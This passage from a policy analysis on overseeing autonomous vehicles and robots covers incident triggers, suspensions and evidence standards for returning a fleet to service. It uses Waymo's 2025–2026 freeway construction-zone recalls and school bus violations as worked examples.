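| Trigger | Response | Chance at the normal rate | Chance if the rate doubles | Chance if it triples |
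|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 or more in a month | The company explains each case within a week | 5% | 55% | 91% |
| 10 or more in a month | The DMV considers a smaller fleet or area | 0.8% | 28% | 76% |

The lower trigger would raise a false alarm about once every 20 months, which is acceptable when the response is only a written explanation. The higher trigger would raise one about once every ten years, but would take three or four months on average to catch a doubled rate. Adding a trigger of 20 immobilizations in three months would help, because the chance of reaching it is about 2% at the normal rate and 82% if the rate doubles.

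The regulator should adjust the rate for mileage, or a company will hit the trigger simply by growing. A city may also want a fixed limit, because stalled cars that block the same bus lane ten times a month delay passengers just as much however many miles the fleet drove.

Mass stalls need a separate trigger because the individual stalls aren't independent of each other. During the San Francisco blackout, a useful trigger might have been ten cars stopped for more than two minutes each within the same half hour. The count should include cars that later drive on by themselves, since nearly all the cars that stopped in the blackout did.

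Simpler triggers can work for smaller robots. The numbers below are illustrations.

| Robot | Trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery robot | Five blocked curb ramps per 1,000 deliveries | Half as many robots in that district |
| Delivery robot | One injury that needs medical treatment | That model stops until the company shares the video and explains the cause |
| Warehouse cart | One collision with a person | Carts stop using that route during the same shift |
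| Humanoid in a shared area | One unexplained fall | The robots go back behind a fence |

The main objection to fixed triggers is that companies will learn to stay just below them. A company could tell its remote staff to nudge a stalled car forward so that it no longer counts as immobilized, or dispute the definition of a "blocked" ramp. The regulator can reduce this problem by comparing the company's figures with 911 calls, bus delays and complaints. When a trigger is reached, the regulator should decide whether to limit or suspend operations, since an automatic suspension could punish a company for a month of bad luck.

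### Acting without a trend

Some events are so serious that the regulator shouldn't wait for a second one before acting. At the 2013 American road death rate, the fleet in the example would have a death about once every eight years. A trigger of three deaths would be far too high, because the fleet would take about 24 years to reach it at that rate. One death isn't enough to prove that the fleet is worse than human drivers, but the regulator may still have good reason to act on it.

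A strange mistake by a driverless car is more worrying than one by a human driver, because every car with the same software may repeat it in the same situation. The regulator should therefore ask whether the company can explain the event, whether it could happen again soon and how badly it could hurt someone. If a car has dragged a person and the company can't yet explain why, stopping the fleet for a few days is reasonable even after millions of safe miles.

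After a minor crash with a clear cause, the regulator can read the report and leave the permit unchanged. This could apply when another driver runs a red light and hits a driverless car that had no time to react.

Concealment can justify action even when nobody was hurt, because most of the regulator's evidence comes from the company. Suppose a regulator knows from its own records of 20 stalls that a company should have reported, but the company reported only 15 of them. If the other five were left out by accident, the regulator can estimate the true total by dividing the reported total by 0.75. But if the company left out the five worst, this correction won't work, and the regulator can no longer rely on the figures behind any of its triggers. It should then require the original logs and video, and suspend the permit if the company won't provide them.

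## Deciding when robots may return

A regulator that has restricted or suspended a fleet eventually has to decide whether the company has fixed the problem. The restriction makes this harder to judge because once cars stop using freeways, for example, the number of freeway incidents falls to zero whether or not the fix works.

A decision to return a robot to service needs an identified cause, a fix, evidence that the fix works, a staged return and conditions for stopping the robot again. The table applies these requirements to a warehouse cart that hit a worker's leg at a blind corner.

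| What the decision needs | For the cart | A poor substitute |
|---|---|---|
| A cause | A technician had remounted the scanner at an angle that left a blind spot | "The sensor had a glitch" |
| A fix that removes the cause | A bracket that holds the scanner only at the right angle | A warning sign at the corner |
| Evidence from the real setting | 300 passes at that corner with a dummy leg, during normal shifts, without a miss | Ten passes in an empty repair bay |
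| A staged return | One cart at half speed for a week, then the others | Every cart back on Monday morning |
| Conditions for stopping again | Any contact or missed detection takes the carts off the route | A promise to monitor the situation |

If a robot passes 300 tests without a miss, the 3/n rule puts its miss rate below about 1%. When nobody can find the cause of a fault, the robot may still return to a narrower job, for example behind a fence or with a safety driver, but the tests have to cover far more situations because nobody knows which one triggers the fault.

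### Waymo's freeway service

Waymo's freeway rides show how a return can go wrong. The company launched them in November 2025, according to Parks (*Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*). In the timeline below, the April to June entries come from Waymo's recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The closed-lane events of October and November come from Rivers and Wilkins (*Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, Wilkins 2026), who both draw on the later federal filing.

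| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 11 and 19, 2026 | Waymo cars drive past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix, once on the 11th and five times on the 19th |
| April 20 | A company safety committee starts reviewing the events and limits freeway driving until Waymo has improved its response to closures |
| May 18 | Seven cars drive between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area |
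| May 19 | Waymo pauses freeway service |
| June 8 | The company's Safety Board decides on a recall, which covers 3,871 vehicles |
| June 16 | Waymo starts installing new software |
| June 25 | Cars begin to return to freeways |
| June 29 | The last of the driverless cars has the new software |
| October 1 to November 6 | Cars enter closed freeway lanes eight more times |
| November 6 | Waymo updates the software again to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes |
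| November 9 | Three cars enter a construction closure |
| November 11 | The California DMV bars Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways |
| By November 17 | Waymo pauses freeway rides nationwide |
| November 19 | Waymo files a new recall, without a final remedy |

The November recall covers 4,488 vehicles using the fifth and sixth generations of Waymo's driving system. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* mentions a report of 3,871 vehicles, but that figure is from the June recall, which covered only the fifth generation. InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis* noted at the time that the new Ojai, which uses the sixth generation, should not be affected. The Machine Record also describes the three November entries as separate occasions, whereas Rivers reports that the recall documents date all three to November 9.

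According to the June filing, Waymo's new software was better at recognizing construction zones, gave them more weight relative to other freeway hazards, and slowed the car when it might be in one. Waymo also improved its tracking of planned closures and gave remote assistants more ability to help. But the filing contains no test results, such as how many closures the new software had faced, on the road or in simulation, and how many it had handled correctly.

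Waymo may well have had good test results that didn't appear in the recall report, since such reports aren't meant to present them. But the public record offers no evidence that the fix worked when the cars returned, 37 days after the pause. The stated cause was also vague. According to the filing, the software had put too much priority on avoiding other hazards "and/or" had failed to recognize the construction zone. These faults need different fixes, each with its own test. A car that doesn't recognize a row of cones needs better perception, while one that recognizes the cones and drives between them anyway needs better priorities.

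In November, a DMV spokesperson told KQED that the latest incidents had followed earlier restrictions and corrective actions. The order stays in force until Waymo shows the department that it has effectively corrected the problem.

Waymo then took its cars off freeways in every market where it had operated on them, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, lists these markets as the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. On November 30, Rivers reported that Waymo was still working on a remedy and was keeping its cars off freeways as an interim measure. By early December, neither Waymo nor the DMV had announced a return to freeways.

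### How many clean days are enough

The 11 closed-lane events in the 40 days from October 1 to November 9 average 0.275 a day. If that rate stayed the same, the chance of 11 days in a row without an event would be e^(−0.275 × 11), or about 5%. So 11 such days, with the same amount of freeway driving, would give Waymo reasonable evidence that its new software had made some difference.

That is a low standard when road crews are at risk. Software that only halved the rate would still have a 22% chance of 11 clean days. Showing a tenfold drop would take about 110 clean days, because a rate one-tenth as high takes ten times as long to rule out. The old rate is also estimated from only 11 events, and allowing for that uncertainty raises the 11 days to about 13 and the 110 days to about 125.

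Many good fixes would fail the longer test. Software exactly ten times better would average three events in 110 days and have only a 5% chance of none. Software 100 times better would pass 74% of the time. The regulator should therefore decide in advance what to do about a single event. It could, for example, extend the test to 173 days, because one event in 173 days is as convincing as none in 110.

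#### Clustered events

All of these figures are valid only if the events are independent. Waymo's weren't, since the 13 spring events in the federal filing happened on just three days. When a road crew sets out cones in a way that the software misinterprets, several cars may make the same mistake there within hours. A better count is the number of separate occasions on which the software failed. The table shows how much this could matter for the 11 later events.

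| Separate occasions behind the 11 events | Clean days to rule out the old rate | Clean days to show a tenfold drop |
|---|---|---|
| 11 (every event is independent) | 11 | 110 |
| 9 (the three on November 9 count as one) | 13 | 133 |
| 4 (the earlier eight also came from only three occasions) | 30 | 300 |

Waymo could show which row is closest by publishing the time and place of each event.

#### The quiet summer

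Waymo's cars began returning to freeways on June 25, 98 days before October 1, when the events in the November recall start. At the autumn rate, the fleet would have had about 27 events in those 98 days. Published accounts of the recall don't mention any from that period, but they don't rule them out.

If there really were none, a regulator who had required 90 clean days would have been satisfied in September, only to be proved wrong by October. Something must then have changed, such as the software, the number of cars, the hours they drove or the way road crews marked closures. The sixth-generation cars can't be the whole explanation, because Wilkins reports that the events involved both generations. Clean days are evidence about the software and conditions at the time, so the company should repeat its closure tests before each major release and whenever freeway service grows substantially.

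### Testing without driverless freeway trips

Waymo's driverless cars could not have entered a closed freeway lane since the pause, so the days since then don't count toward any of these totals. The company needs another way to collect evidence, and that evidence is better measured in encounters with closures than in days.

The number of closures the cars passed during those 40 days isn't public, but suppose it was 4,400 and they entered 11, or one in 400. Passing 1,200 closures without entering any would then rule out the old rate, and passing 12,000 would show a tenfold drop.

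Supervised driving is the most realistic way to get those encounters. The DMV's order applies to Waymo's permits for deployment and driverless testing, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026), so it appears to allow freeway tests with a safety driver. Fifty supervised cars that each passed four closures a night would reach 1,200 encounters in six nights and 12,000 in 60. They would have to pass many different closures, because 50 cars passing the same well-marked one provide little more evidence than a single car.

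A safety driver should take over before the car reaches the cones around a closed lane, so nobody sees whether the car would have entered it. Engineers can estimate what the car would have done by replaying the recording in a simulator without the takeover. The company should report every takeover near a closure, along with that estimate. Otherwise it could call every takeover a precaution and claim a perfect record.

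**Closed-course trials** suit situations too dangerous to try near a road crew. Testers can copy the May closures by placing cones along a lane, then adding a hazard that might lead the software to steer between the cones, such as a car braking hard ahead. They can also knock over a few cones, turn off the lights, wet the road or have two cars imitate a highway patrol traffic break. But testers can stage only the situations they think of, and the software may learn to handle their track rather than real closures.

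In **replayed encounters**, the new software drives through recordings of past closures, including the 24 known entries into closed lanes. The engineers should run the old software first. If it enters the closed lane in only 15 of those 24 replays, the simulator is missing something that mattered on the road, and a perfect score for the new software would be weaker evidence that the problem is fixed. The replays should also include thousands of ordinary stretches of freeway, since software that brakes at every stray cone could cause rear-end crashes at 65 mph.

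Replays are easy enough to repeat for every release, but their main limitation is that the other vehicles in a recording don't react when the new software drives differently. If the car slows earlier than it did in the recording, the truck behind may drive through it in the simulator. Newer simulators can make other vehicles react realistically, but those reactions also need to be checked.

### The school bus update

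Waymo explained the cause of its school bus violations much more precisely. According to the recall report published by NHTSA, a software release dated August 20, 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After the change, the software could treat a car waiting for a school bus as being in the bus's way. An older feature, designed to keep cars from holding up buses and other priority vehicles, then made the car drive on. The problem arose from the combination of the new software and the older feature, which is a good reason to retest old features after a change elsewhere.

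Waymo's engineers found the fault in October. The company validated an urgent update and installed it on every affected car between November 5 and 17. The report calls the validation successful but doesn't describe it.

In December Waymo announced a recall of 3,067 vehicles. School authorities in Texas had asked it to suspend service in their districts, but according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), the company declined because it believed its software update was sufficient. On January 12, 2026, eight weeks after the last car got the update, there was another incident with an Austin school bus, and there was one more on January 14. The NTSB is investigating both, along with similar incidents in the district.

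On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query on 2,895 Waymo vehicles to investigate whether a recall's remedy had worked. Most of the incidents the agency had identified took place after November 17, 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Investigators will assess the remedy and look for the causes of the later incidents, as Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports. They have not yet concluded that the remedy failed.

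That most of the incidents came after the update is weaker evidence against the fix than it sounds, because the fault existed for only about nine weeks before the update was complete and the period afterward was much longer. If, hypothetically, there were 20 incidents in the nine school weeks before the update and 30 in the 30 school weeks after it, 60% would have come after the fix even though the weekly rate had fallen by more than half. Bot Mutiny notes that the total count isn't public, so outsiders can't do this calculation with the real figures.

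Even halving the rate of incidents would be a poor result for an update meant to end the behavior. But the later incidents may have causes that the update didn't address. In the case described earlier, a Waymo car passed a school bus after a remote assistant gave it wrong information, and changing the software's priorities would not prevent that mistake. Investigators should sort the incidents by cause before they judge the update. If the original fault caused most of them, the update failed. Otherwise, Waymo fixed one problem and then treated the whole behavior as solved.

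Waymo replies that it has received no school bus citations since March 2026 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). This is encouraging, but the period includes the summer vacation, when few school buses run. Citations also miss some violations. The first known case, in September 2025, led to no citation, and Waymo found it through its own monitoring.

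Schools can supply a better count, and St-Pierre reports that they recorded 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta. If the districts and Waymo also counted the times a car waited correctly for a stopped bus, they could calculate a failure rate. The 300 encounters without a violation in the earlier school bus example might not be enough, because the failure rate could still be as high as 1%, which is high when children are crossing the road.

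### Who judges the fix

Waymo's committees decided when to restrict freeway driving and when to issue the recalls. The June filing contains no mention of outside approval for the return. Its first version, which NHTSA dates June 17, described the planned remedy only briefly. A detailed description followed on July 2, a week after the cars started to return.

NHTSA doesn't normally approve a software fix before a company installs it. In its letter on the June recall, NHTSA acknowledged Waymo's notification and asked the company to check the details. Waymo had also recalled cars earlier in 2026 because they could drive into flooded roads. Its interim remedy was to tighten the cars' weather limits and update their maps. NHTSA required another report describing the final remedy, but it can't tell from a description whether the remedy works.

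| Judge | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The company | It has the recordings, the software and the engineers, and can act within hours | It loses money while the robots are parked |
| The permit authority | It can keep the robots out until it has seen enough evidence | It has few specialists and depends on the company's data |
| The product-safety authority | It can demand records from the whole country and challenge a weak remedy | It often checks after the robots have returned |
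| An outside assessor | It can run its own tests and has no stake in the launch date | It needs time, money and access, and may want the company's business again |

As with a safety case, the company has to do most of the work, but it shouldn't be the only judge of whether a serious fault is gone, especially if an earlier fix failed.

Federal authorities can correct a company's judgment, but slowly. NHTSA opened its first school bus investigation after a media report of a single incident (*Information Request ID PE25013-1*, 2025). It opened its query into the remedy almost a year after Waymo had installed it. The NTSB investigates independently and in depth but can only recommend changes.

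In California, the DMV is therefore the best body to make the final decision on Waymo's return to freeways. It can wait until Waymo persuades it. The department hasn't published how many miles, closures or days without an incident would be enough. Some flexibility is useful while the cause is uncertain, but with a published standard, Waymo would know what data to collect and either side would find it harder to change the terms later.

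An outside assessor could test the new software, which is the task the DMV is least equipped to do. The assessor would choose perhaps 200 recorded closures that Waymo's engineers had not used to develop the fix, run the software through them and report the results directly to the DMV. The DMV should choose the assessor and charge Waymo for the work.

The strongest objection to outside testing is that it causes delay. The earlier argument that suspensions cause injuries is weaker here because the cars still serve city streets, so a few weeks of testing are easier to justify. A deadline of, say, 15 working days for the assessor's report would limit the delay.

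A simpler process is enough for most robots. In a warehouse, a technician who didn't make the repair can run the tests before the safety manager approves the return. City staff can watch a repaired delivery robot cross the street where it failed.

### A staged return to freeways

The table shows one possible plan for a fleet with Waymo's freeway problem. The closure counts use the assumed rate of one entry per 400 closures.

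| Stage | Evidence needed to move on | What stops it |
|---|---|---|
| Replays and closed course | Correct behavior in the 24 known entries and the assessor's 200 closures | Any entry into a closed lane |
| Freeways with safety drivers, mostly at night | 1,200 varied closures without an entry or a takeover that prevented one | Any such entry or takeover |
| Driverless service on a few freeways, in hours with little roadwork | A total of 12,000 closures without an entry, most of them from continued supervised driving | Any entry into a closed lane |
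| Full freeway service | Closure tests before every major release | Two entries within 30 days, or one where workers are present |

Companies often start driverless operation without passengers, but the people most at risk here are road crews, and an empty car is just as dangerous to them. Limiting when and where the cars drive protects crews better. Planned closures are often at night, so a daytime service would encounter fewer of them. The company could also start on freeways where the road agency sends it reliable information about closures.

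A small driverless fleet also takes a long time to produce evidence. If a tenth of the cars return, they need 1,100 days to drive as much as the whole fleet drives in 110. The plan therefore keeps safety drivers on the night shift while the daytime service is running.

The stopping conditions should be in writing before the first car returns. In May, Waymo paused freeway service the day after seven cars entered closed lanes. In the autumn, Waymo responded to eight entries over five weeks with a software update on November 6, but the nationwide pause came only after three more entries and the DMV's order. A rule stopping service after two entries within 30 days would have ended driverless freeway trips by the third of those 11 entries, unless several cars had entered at once.
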